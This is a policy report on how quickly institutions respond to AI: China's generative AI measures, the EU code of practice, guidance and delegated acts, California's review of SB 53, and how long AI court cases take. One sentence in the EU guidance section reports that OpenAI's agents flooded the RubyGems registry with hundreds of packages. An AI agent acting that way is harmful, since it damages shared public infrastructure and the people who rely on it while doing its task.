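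## How did China write generative AI rules in months?

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, less than half the time NIST took to publish its voluntary supplement. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the work on the rules, which are called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services.

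| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT released | 30 November 2022 | |
| Draft measures published | 11 April 2023 | 132 |
| Public comments closed | 10 May 2023 | 29 |
| Final text published | 13 July 2023 | 64 |
| Measures in force | 15 August 2023 | 33 |

The draft took effect after 126 days. The whole response took 258 days, just over a quarter of the time the EU took to apply its duties for general-purpose models. At the rate METR has estimated since 2023, time horizons doubled about twice in that period.

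China's comment period was about as long as the shortest ones US agencies usually allow, based on the closing date given in Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. China saved time before and after the comment period. The 16 US rules that GAO studied took an average of 2.7 years to reach a proposal, while the CAC had a draft in just over four months.

### Why the CAC could move so quickly

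The measures are a departmental rule, a binding regulation that ministries and similar bodies issue under existing statutes. Sheehan (2023) notes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that neither the State Council (China's cabinet) nor the National People's Congress (its legislature) took part in making the country's first AI regulations. The CAC writes the draft, and other ministries sign the final version. Seven bodies signed the generative AI measures.

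The measures are based on laws the legislature had already passed, including the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and later laws on data security and personal information. Most of the measures' penalties come from these laws. Measuring the response time from ChatGPT's release leaves out the years it took to pass them.

The CAC also had two recent rules to build on. One, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and online shops. The other covers "deep synthesis", a Chinese term for AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The CAC and two ministries signed the second rule on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out.

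Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, presents the deep synthesis rule as a striking case of rapid obsolescence. Officials wrote it with deepfakes in mind and soon decided they needed another rule for chatbots. But much of the older work remained useful. The generative AI measures refer providers to the deep synthesis rule for labelling duties and to the recommendation rule for filing.

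That filing system, the algorithm registry, probably saved the most time. Companies use it to submit details of an algorithm, including the data used to train it, and a security assessment. Sheehan describes tools like this as "regulatory scaffolding" because officials can reuse them in each new rule. By 2023, the CAC no longer had to design a reporting system or explain to companies how to use one.

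The CAC's staff had also had time to learn. In 2019, the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the committee ran workshops with companies and academics. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), the CAC may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation. A draft usually goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, and then back to the ministries, but the CAC controls the timetable.

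Calling the measures "interim" also helped. Chinese regulators often issue a rule quickly and follow it with another when the first proves inadequate, so they can accept a text they expect to revise. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct. But the measures set no expiry or review date, so they don't require the CAC to revisit them.

### What the consultation changed

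The final text was much milder than the draft. The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with AGORA's translation of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
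|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to increase these qualities |
| Research and internal use | Scope includes research and development | Exempt if the public has no access to the service |
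| Security assessment and filing | Required for all public services | Required for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited content | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Fines set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

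The changes to the accuracy duties mattered most. Language models sometimes produce false statements, and no developer knew how to prevent this completely, so the draft would have made almost every chatbot unlawful. Companies can meet the duty in the final rules to take effective measures, though officials must decide how much effort is enough.

The research exemption may have changed less than the translations suggest. The Chinese wording of the draft can be read as covering research and development only where it leads to a public service. On that reading, the final text made an existing limit explicit. Either way, the measures don't apply to a company that develops a model and uses it only internally.

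Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, and technology companies lobbied quietly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank. Baidu had a direct interest because it had released a chatbot to invited users a month before the draft rules. The government had reasons to listen, since ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, US export controls threatened their supply of chips, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023.

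Consultation changed the rule substantially, and the final text came only 64 days after comments closed. The process was much less open than US notice and comment, because most drafting in China happens in private. Outsiders can compare the draft and final texts, but they often have to guess why a clause changed. The core political requirements stayed almost the same, and the final measures still require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bear responsibility as the producers of generated content.

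### Were China's other AI rules as fast?

The generative AI measures were the fastest of five national rules on algorithms and AI to go from draft to taking effect, but none of the others took much more than a year.

| Rule | Draft | In force | Days from draft to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 186 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 347 |
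| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 126 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 336 to 365 |
| Human-like AI services | 27 December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 200 |

R is much longer for some of these rules. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, first attacked the idea of letting algorithms select news in December 2016, more than five years before the recommendation rule took effect. Deepfakes became a public issue in February 2019, when a video that replaced one actress's face with another's went viral. The deep synthesis rule came into force 47 months later.

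Officials also acted during those years. In April 2018, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao, a popular news app run by algorithms, for three weeks. In November 2019, about three months after a face-swapping app became a sensation, the CAC issued a rule that banned AI-generated fake news and required labels on false audio and video. Sheehan writes that this rule sacrificed specificity for speed. The CAC later had to return to the subject twice.

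Regulators returned to the subject a second time with the labelling rules of 2025, which require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. They adopted the rules in mid-March, leaving companies about five and a half months to prepare. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, report that a national standard with the technical details took effect on the same day as the rules. China avoided the EU's problem with late standards because bodies that answer to the same regulator wrote the rules and the standard in parallel.

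The rules on human-like AI services deal mainly with AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to watch for signs of dependence, remind users after two hours to take a break, and have a person take over a conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. Companies would also have needed each user's separate consent to train models on that user's conversations.

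The public had until 25 January 2026 to comment on the draft rules, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The CAC and four other bodies published the final rules on 10 April. These cover "sustained" emotional interaction, according to Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026). The draft's definition did not include the word "sustained" and could have covered almost any chatbot, so officials seem to have narrowed the scope.

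These rules took effect 200 days after the draft was released, but the CAC had already considered the problem in 2023, when its draft measures would have required providers to protect all users from addiction. The final measures kept this duty only for minors, and Singer and Sheehan found no follow-up enforcement. The CAC proposed detailed protections for adults 29 months after it dropped the general requirement. An iterative system lets officials correct a mistake like this quickly once they decide to act, but it doesn't ensure that they notice the mistake or act on it soon.

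### The national AI law

China has been much slower with a comprehensive AI law. In June 2023, while the CAC was revising its generative AI measures, the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft for the National People's Congress. Sheehan expected the draft in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to 18 months of revision. The law remained on the State Council's legislative plan for 2024 but not for 2025.

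The Carnegie Endowment attributes the delay to the government's turn towards economic growth and its preference for adjusting existing rules. Legal scholars have tried to fill the gap by drafting model laws. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a third group, at Nanjing University, released its model law on 9 April 2026, 34 months after the State Council's announcement.

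China's political system alone therefore can't explain the speed of the 2023 measures. The same government moved quickly when one agency could issue a narrow rule under existing law, and slowly when a broad statute had to reconcile the interests of many ministries and companies. But leaders chose to put the statute aside, so its delay doesn't show how long the legislature would need if they wanted it passed.

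### Enforcement

The registry has become the main way to enforce the rules on generative AI. Registration was supposed to give officials information, and the recommendation rule only required companies to file within ten working days of starting a service. From 2023, regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made registration work much like a licence. The measures did not spell out this change.

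The measures also took effect before companies had a published test to pass. A standards body released a draft test in October 2023. The draft required more than 90% of a model's answers to prompts on sensitive subjects, such as politics and race, to be acceptable, and it limited how many such prompts the model could refuse. Until the draft came out, companies had to negotiate informally with officials. This saved time, but gave officials broad discretion and made it hard for a company to know whether it was getting the same treatment as its competitors.

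According to the Carnegie Endowment, companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. These figures show that the system was operating and did not stop companies from launching products. They don't cover how many applications the CAC turned down, how often it punished violations or how long companies waited.

Other evidence of compliance is mixed. Platforms added a way to switch off recommendation algorithms, and food delivery companies loosened the time limits in their software after the 2022 rule required them to protect workers. But the Carnegie Endowment considers many provisions of the first two rules too vague to enforce, including a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". Companies reacted to the rules on human-like services before the start date. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the largest, planned to disable custom humanlike agents, according to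 the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

### Content and dangerous capabilities

China's quick rules mostly concern the content AI systems show the public. Zou and Zhang find that the 2023 measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content, and the CAC's audits have concentrated on how models answer politically sensitive questions. The CAC had controlled online content since 2014, so it already had the authority, the staff and a clear idea of what it wanted. It had no comparable experience in testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

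The research exemption also means that a developer could train a model with dangerous cyber capabilities and use it internally for months, with no duty under the measures until it offered the model to the public. The SAFE AI Act in the US Congress is an attempt to close the same gap.

China has moved more slowly on these risks. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision, but for months there was no clear sign of a government-backed institution for frontier safety. Around January 2025, 16 Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments. A few weeks later came an association that describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad.

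China's binding rules have begun to cover more of AI development. Measures issued on 20 March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Outside experts must also review some high-risk work, but the firm's examples involve effects on people's behaviour, emotions and health, which are closer to the concerns behind the companion rules than to cyberattacks or weapons.

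## Are codes of practice, guidance and delegated acts faster?

China's internet regulator could write its generative AI rules in months because earlier laws had already given it the power. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission publish guidance on what the Act means, change parts of the Act by delegated act, or have experts write a code of practice. None of these requires a new law, but they differ greatly in legal force.

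| Instrument | Legal force | Time taken under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance, but nobody has to sign | 283 days from kick-off to the final text |
| Guidance | Sets out how the Commission reads the law, and binds at most the Commission itself | 87 days from the start of consultation |
| Delegated act | Changes the law for everyone, within limits set by the Act | About four to seven months from published draft to entry into force, plus preparation |

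### The code for general-purpose AI

The Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code fills in details. The Act doesn't specify, for instance, what a developer's copyright policy should contain. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) count 40 measures in the final version of the code. One requires signatories' web crawlers to obey robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to tell automated visitors to stay away.

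| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Kick-off meeting | 30 September 2024 | |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 45 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 35 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 82 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 121 |
| Commission and member states find the code adequate | 1 August 2025 | 22 |

The EU AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the general-purpose AI code of practice. *EU Extends Deadline to Participate in Development of General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, gave April 2025 as the expected date for the final version. The final code came out 69 days after the deadline and 23 days before the duties it covers began to apply.

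The independent experts leading work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI took 80 days to produce the first two drafts and 203 days for the last two. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final revision took more than three months after that.

Nearly 1,400 participants had joined the first round, and some of their disagreements had no technical solution. On copyright, rights-holders wanted strict limits on the use of their works in training, while developers wanted more freedom. Rights-holders also disliked robots.txt but had not agreed on a replacement. Marcelin and Apraxine point out that politics had shifted too. The Commission was now promising to cut red tape, and several European industries were asking it to pause the Act altogether.

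Even so, the code was far quicker than the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, which are taking about three and a half years. A second code under the Act, on labelling AI-generated content, took about seven months from its start in November 2025 to publication on 10 June 2026. The Commission approved it as adequate four weeks later.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba appears on the list.

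A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, a non-signatory must report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and explain how they satisfy the Act. It may also face more requests for information and access to its models. The Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code.

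Signing a code does not bring the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. In its opinion on the labelling code, quoted in Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, the Commission warns that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The Commission doesn't appear to have revised the general-purpose AI code since July 2025. Its website still offered the original three chapters in September 2026. The AI Office has promised a review at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years. A revised code would start with no signatories, and the Commission would have to invite companies to sign it.

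In the meantime, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's existing commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and adds a detailed checklist. It was published on 28 October, more than 15 months after the code.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission opened a consultation on guidelines for general-purpose models on 22 April 2025 and issued them on 18 July, 87 days later. Companies then had 15 days before the duties applied. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes the guidelines as partly a response to companies' complaints about the regulatory burden.

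Guidance can fix a poorly drafted law, at least until someone challenges the fix in court. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition before they added the rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A cyberattack that causes no physical damage might fall outside it. Under the guidelines, the Commission therefore also counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model.

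In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) finds this reading persuasive because reporting is meant to keep regulators informed about systemic risks. The reading matters in practice because only the Commission enforces these rules. But it doesn't bind companies or courts, and companies may read the duty more narrowly. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the public software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages. Herbosch suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

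Guidance can also be late. The Commission was supposed to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems count as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, officials wanted more time to make the guidance legally certain. A draft appeared only after 7 May, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports, and was still open to revision. By then, negotiators had agreed to postpone the duties the guidance was meant to explain.

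### How a delegated act works

A delegated act has real legal force, so it comes with more checks. The European Commission's *Article 97* page, part of its online edition of the Act, sets out most of the procedure:

1. The Commission prepares a draft and consults experts chosen by each member state. This step has no time limit.
2. It normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public feedback.
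3. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council at the same time.
4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act enters into force if neither objects, or earlier if both confirm that they won't.

The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object to a delegated act, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither has to assemble a majority in favour, which removes the part of lawmaking that took longest for the AI Act.

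The feedback and objection periods add up to only about four months, or seven with the extension, but preparation can easily take longer than both. The 2026 Omnibus, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, suggests how long legislators expect it to take. It requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that limit overlap between the AI Act and other product laws by 2 August 2027, about a year after the Omnibus entered into force. With the objection period, those acts might take effect between November 2027 and February 2028, 15 to 18 months after the Omnibus did.

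### The $10^{25}$ threshold

Legislators expected the Act's systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations to become outdated, so they required the Commission to change it by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

One reason to change it is the growing use of computing power at the answering stage, known as inference-time reasoning. A common approximation for the computing power used to train a language model is

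$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts $D$ at around 15 trillion for leading models at the time. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on that much text would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold.

Generating a token takes roughly $2N$ operations. If the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, it uses about 100 times as much computation to answer a question and will often do better on hard problems. Its training compute remains $9 \times 10^{24}$, so the presumption still doesn't apply.

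The threshold covers part of the shift to reasoning, because developers use computing power to teach a model to reason, and the Act's recitals count computing power used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning. Caputo wrote when several companies were reportedly disappointed with the results of larger training runs, and predicted that this approach might be ending. The threshold has the same problem whether or not that prediction was right.

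Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, but officials first have to know which models to examine. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than its legal status as a presumption suggests, because it is the only clear cut-off.

The threshold can also catch models that are no longer near the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold, which reflected the technology of 2023, within months. Raising it would spare these models but also let more capable reasoning models escape the presumption. A better amendment might raise the threshold and add capability benchmarks, which the Act allows. That takes more expertise than changing the threshold alone, especially when frontier models can saturate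 a new benchmark in about a year.

Experts and EU governments had urged an update, according to Bertuzzi, but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave the threshold as $10^{25}$ on 23 November 2026, almost 28 months after the Commission received the power to amend it. The feedback and objection periods take at most seven of those months. Most of the delay therefore comes from preparing an amendment and deciding to act, which a faster procedure would not shorten. "When necessary" sets no date, so the Commission can keep postponing that decision.

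### California's annual review

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

The department can only recommend changes, though, and the legislature has to pass them. California statutes normally take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028. A delegated act could be faster once the Commission had a draft, but California's officials have to consider the question.

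California could combine a fixed review with a power to change its reporting rules by regulation. In *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes letting the state's emergency services office add new categories of reportable incident this way. It also proposes that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their foundation models, however much computing power was used to train them. LawAI expects more efficient algorithms to produce models that outperform today's frontier models with less than $10^{26}$ operations of training. A reporting duty that didn't depend on the computing power used to train each model would need updating less often.

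### Are these routes fast only because they are weak?

Codes of practice, guidance and delegated acts are faster to some extent. A company can leave the EU code at any time, and xAI could accept one chapter and decline the others. The AI Office also promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments merely because they needed time to implement them. Companies would have had much more reason to fight over each measure in a binding text.

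Unlike a purely voluntary agreement such as the White House accord, the code rests on binding duties. But those duties became enforceable only in August 2026, so finishing the code in July 2025 gave companies more time to prepare but did not shorten R. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

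The Commission could give the code more force through an implementing act, which would make it generally valid across the EU. National experts could block the act by a qualified majority. The Commission still described the code as voluntary in September 2026.

Industry influence is harder to judge. Developers have leverage over a code because it is of little use if the largest of them refuse to sign. Companies can also lobby over a delegated act, but they can't opt out of it. Some technology companies welcomed the changes in the final version of the code, while others complained that it went beyond the AI Act. Civil society groups acknowledged improvements but were still dissatisfied. These mixed reactions don't show that industry captured the process. However, signatories still have a role through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the code.

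All three routes also depend on what legislators have already enacted. The Commission can issue delegated acts only on a fixed list of provisions. The list includes the compute threshold but not the definition of a serious incident, which the Commission can only reinterpret through guidance. Herbosch notes that it is uncertain how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, since its rules centre on models placed on the EU market. If a court decided that the Act excludes internal models, the Commission could not bring them in with a new code or guideline. It would have to propose an amendment, and even the Omnibus took 250 days.

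## How long do courts take in AI disputes?

Only a court ruling or an amendment can settle whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses internally, and a court can't rule until somebody brings a case. The case may then take years. US federal courts take a median of almost three years to get a civil dispute to trial, although they can block a government order within weeks while the case continues.

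### The steps of a civil case

| Step | What happens | Typical timing in US federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The claimant sets out the facts and the legal claim | Start |
| Response | The defendant answers or moves to dismiss, arguing that the claim would fail even if every alleged fact were true | 21 days, often 51 with an extension |
| Evidence gathering | Both sides exchange documents and question witnesses | At least six months in most complex cases |
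| Summary judgment | The judge decides without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute | About 18 months after filing |
| Trial | A jury or judge decides the disputed facts | Median of 33.7 months after filing |
| Appeal | Appeal judges review the decision, mainly for legal errors | Median of 10.2 months after the notice of appeal |

The timings for the first four steps come from an article on the legal website JD Supra that analyzes North Carolina's federal courts. The trial figure is for the year to 30 June 2026 and comes from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. The appeal figure comes from U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A* and includes criminal cases.

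Few civil cases reach trial. Most claimants settle, give up or lose early, so the median case ended after 6.9 months. According to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*, the federal court in Manhattan closed 9,565 civil cases in the year to September 2025, only 87 of them during a trial. Those 87 took a median of 51.7 months, compared with 3.5 months for cases that ended without any court action. The overall median is therefore a poor guide to how long a dispute will last when both sides have the money and the motive to continue.

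The national median is also volatile. It was 22.5 months in the year to June 2025, probably because one court in northern Florida was closing almost 150,000 cases with a median age of about four years.

Waits for trial vary widely between courts. The median was 28.6 months in central Florida, 29.9 in northern California, 38.4 in Manhattan and 66.4 in Washington, DC. *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them* (Tata, 2026) reports that the fastest court of 2025, in southern Florida, took 16.4 months. Even during that wait, AI time horizons that double every four months would double four times. During the national median wait, they would double eight times.

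### Four AI cases

| Case | Filed | Latest event | Months since filing | System at issue | Developer's newer system by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | December 2023 | Awaiting summary judgment, November 2026 | About 35 | GPT-4 and earlier models | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (London) | January 2023 | Judgment, November 2025; appeal hearing due November 2026 | About 34 to judgment, 46 to the hearing | Early versions of Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
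| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | Settlement, September 2025 | About 13 | Claude models released by mid-2024 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 | About 15 | Character.AI chatbots of 2023 and early 2024 | Later versions, with open-ended chat closed to minors |

The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they copied its articles to train competing products. The companies argue that training is "fair use", an exception in US copyright law. A dozen similar cases joined this one before a single Manhattan judge, Sidney Stein, in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The parties asked Stein for summary judgment in September 2026, and he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November.

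The amount of evidence accounts for part of the delay. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's expert searched 20 million chats and reported 24 outputs that reproduced articles word for word, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026). The count of 24 comes from OpenAI's own brief, so the publishers have reason to dispute it.

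The Trump administration has used the case to advance its own policy. Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* reports that the Justice Department told the court that the public benefits of AI training far outweigh any competitive harm. Filing a brief like this takes much less time than passing a statute, but the judge can reject it.

If Judge Stein ruled in January 2027 and the loser appealed immediately, an appeal of median length would end about four years after the Times sued. The ruling could still be useful then, because whether copying text for training is fair use depends only partly on the model. A decision about GPT-4 would largely apply to its successors.

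Findings about a particular model's behavior become outdated faster. In the London case, the High Court found that Stability AI had infringed Getty's trade marks only in a few early Stable Diffusion images that reproduced Getty's watermarks, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. By then, Stable Diffusion 3.5 had been out for a year. Whether a trained model can itself count as an infringing copy, the question in Getty's remaining copyright claim, is more durable. The High Court said no, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was due to argue the point before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

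*Bartz* moved much faster. Ten months after three authors sued Anthropic, a judge in California ruled that training on their books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The judge then let the authors represent the owners of nearly half a million works. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per infringed work, so Anthropic faced a total of about $360 million to $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion before trial. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement to July 2026, but the parties announced it in September 2025.

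In *Garcia*, a mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its Character.AI chatbots heavily, died by suicide. A Florida judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, 15 months after she sued and about ten months before the planned trial. As a result, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. Settlements save time, but they don't set a precedent that other companies would have to take into account.

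### Interim relief

Courts can act much faster by granting interim relief, a temporary order made before they decide the case. In the US, a claimant usually has to show that it will probably win and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that money could not repair. The judge also weighs the public interest and the harm to the other side.

Anthropic asked two courts for such an order in the same dispute, and one granted it while the other refused. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

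| | Federal district court, northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a "supply chain risk" under the statute | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Interim decision | Blocked the designation in late March | Refused in early April to suspend the designation |
| Final decision | Set the designation aside on 27 August | Upheld the designation on 25 September |
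| Time from designation to final decision | 177 days | 206 days |

The interim decisions came about three and five weeks after the designation. The final decisions took six to seven months, which is still quick for a federal court. The judges did not need a trial because the dispute was mainly about what the statutes meant and the reasons the government had given.

The refusal in Washington had lasting consequences because the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. If that order followed within days of the designation, the deadline passed in early September, about three weeks before the court ruled on 25 September. A victory then would have come too late to prevent most of the disruption.

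Anthropic's win in California gave it limited protection because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep contractors at risk. Anthropic has challenged the two-to-one decision in Washington. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its product.

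A court lengthens another institution's response time when it suspends that institution's measure. California's governor signed a law against deceptive AI-generated election material on 17 September 2024, and it took effect immediately. A federal judge blocked most of it 15 days later on free-speech grounds and struck it down the next year. The Supreme Court similarly stopped OSHA's vaccination rule for large companies.

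Some of this delay is worthwhile because, without interim relief, officials could impose an unlawful order and get most of what they wanted before a judge ruled on it. In Anthropic's case, the California court found that the government had designated the company partly to punish it for speaking publicly about AI policy.

Courts can take more than a year to decide even a request for a temporary order. In November 2023, music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics asked for an order restricting the company's use of the lyrics in training. The case moved from Tennessee to California, and a judge refused the request in March 2025, 16 months after the first motion. By then, Anthropic had moved from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

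Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes AI tools for lawyers, based its case on the speed of AI. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Legion, which employs Canadian developers, sued the government 11 days later. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a company could not regain the ground it lost while the model was unavailable. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion also planned to ask for a preliminary order against enforcement.

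An ordinary judgment would have come too late to help Legion much. The median civil case in the Washington court takes 7.1 months, which for Legion would mean late January 2027, but Anthropic released the successor model, Fable 5.1, 70 days after Legion sued. Legion's case was also difficult because the 2018 export-control law exempts such orders from most ordinary court review.

### What courts can do about catastrophic risk

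Anthropic did not join Legion's suit, and it publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate, so a court might never review a disputed order unless someone else is willing and entitled to sue.

Finding a suitable claimant is even harder when the harm has not happened yet. US federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. Someone who fears that next year's model could help terrorists build a weapon would probably fail this test. After an attack, many people could sue, but a court could then only award survivors compensation and try to prevent another attack.

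Legislatures can partly solve this problem by creating duties that officials can enforce before anyone is hurt. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a required safety framework. A court could order a penalty for that failure without deciding how likely a catastrophe was.

Claimants also need proof, and developers hold most of it. Stability AI admitted that its model was trained on Getty's pictures, but Getty had to show that the copying took place in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes Getty's difficulty in proving this to the complexity of the training process, Stability's limited records, and Getty's own mistakes in following up the evidence. Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial, after Stability's witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers abroad.

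Causation could be harder to prove after an AI-assisted attack. Victims might have to show that a particular model gave the attacker help that was not available elsewhere, and that reasonable precautions by the developer would have prevented the attack. If the attacker used several models, or a modified copy of one with published weights, victims might not know which company to sue.

Liability can still change a company's behaviour long before a judgment, because managers can estimate what a harm might cost them. A simple version of this expected liability is

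$$L = p \times q \times \min(D, A),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the harm, $q$ is the probability that victims win if it happens, $D$ is the damage and $A$ is the most the company can pay. A company that wants to minimise its costs will pay for a precaution if it lowers $L$ by more than the precaution costs.

Character.AI's response to litigation is consistent with this. It announced new safety features around the time Garcia sued, and closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, before any court had found it liable. It also faced other lawsuits, a federal inquiry and new legislation, so these changes can't be attributed to Garcia's case alone. Stability AI agreed to block the prompts Getty had complained about, although Mondaq doubts that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory.

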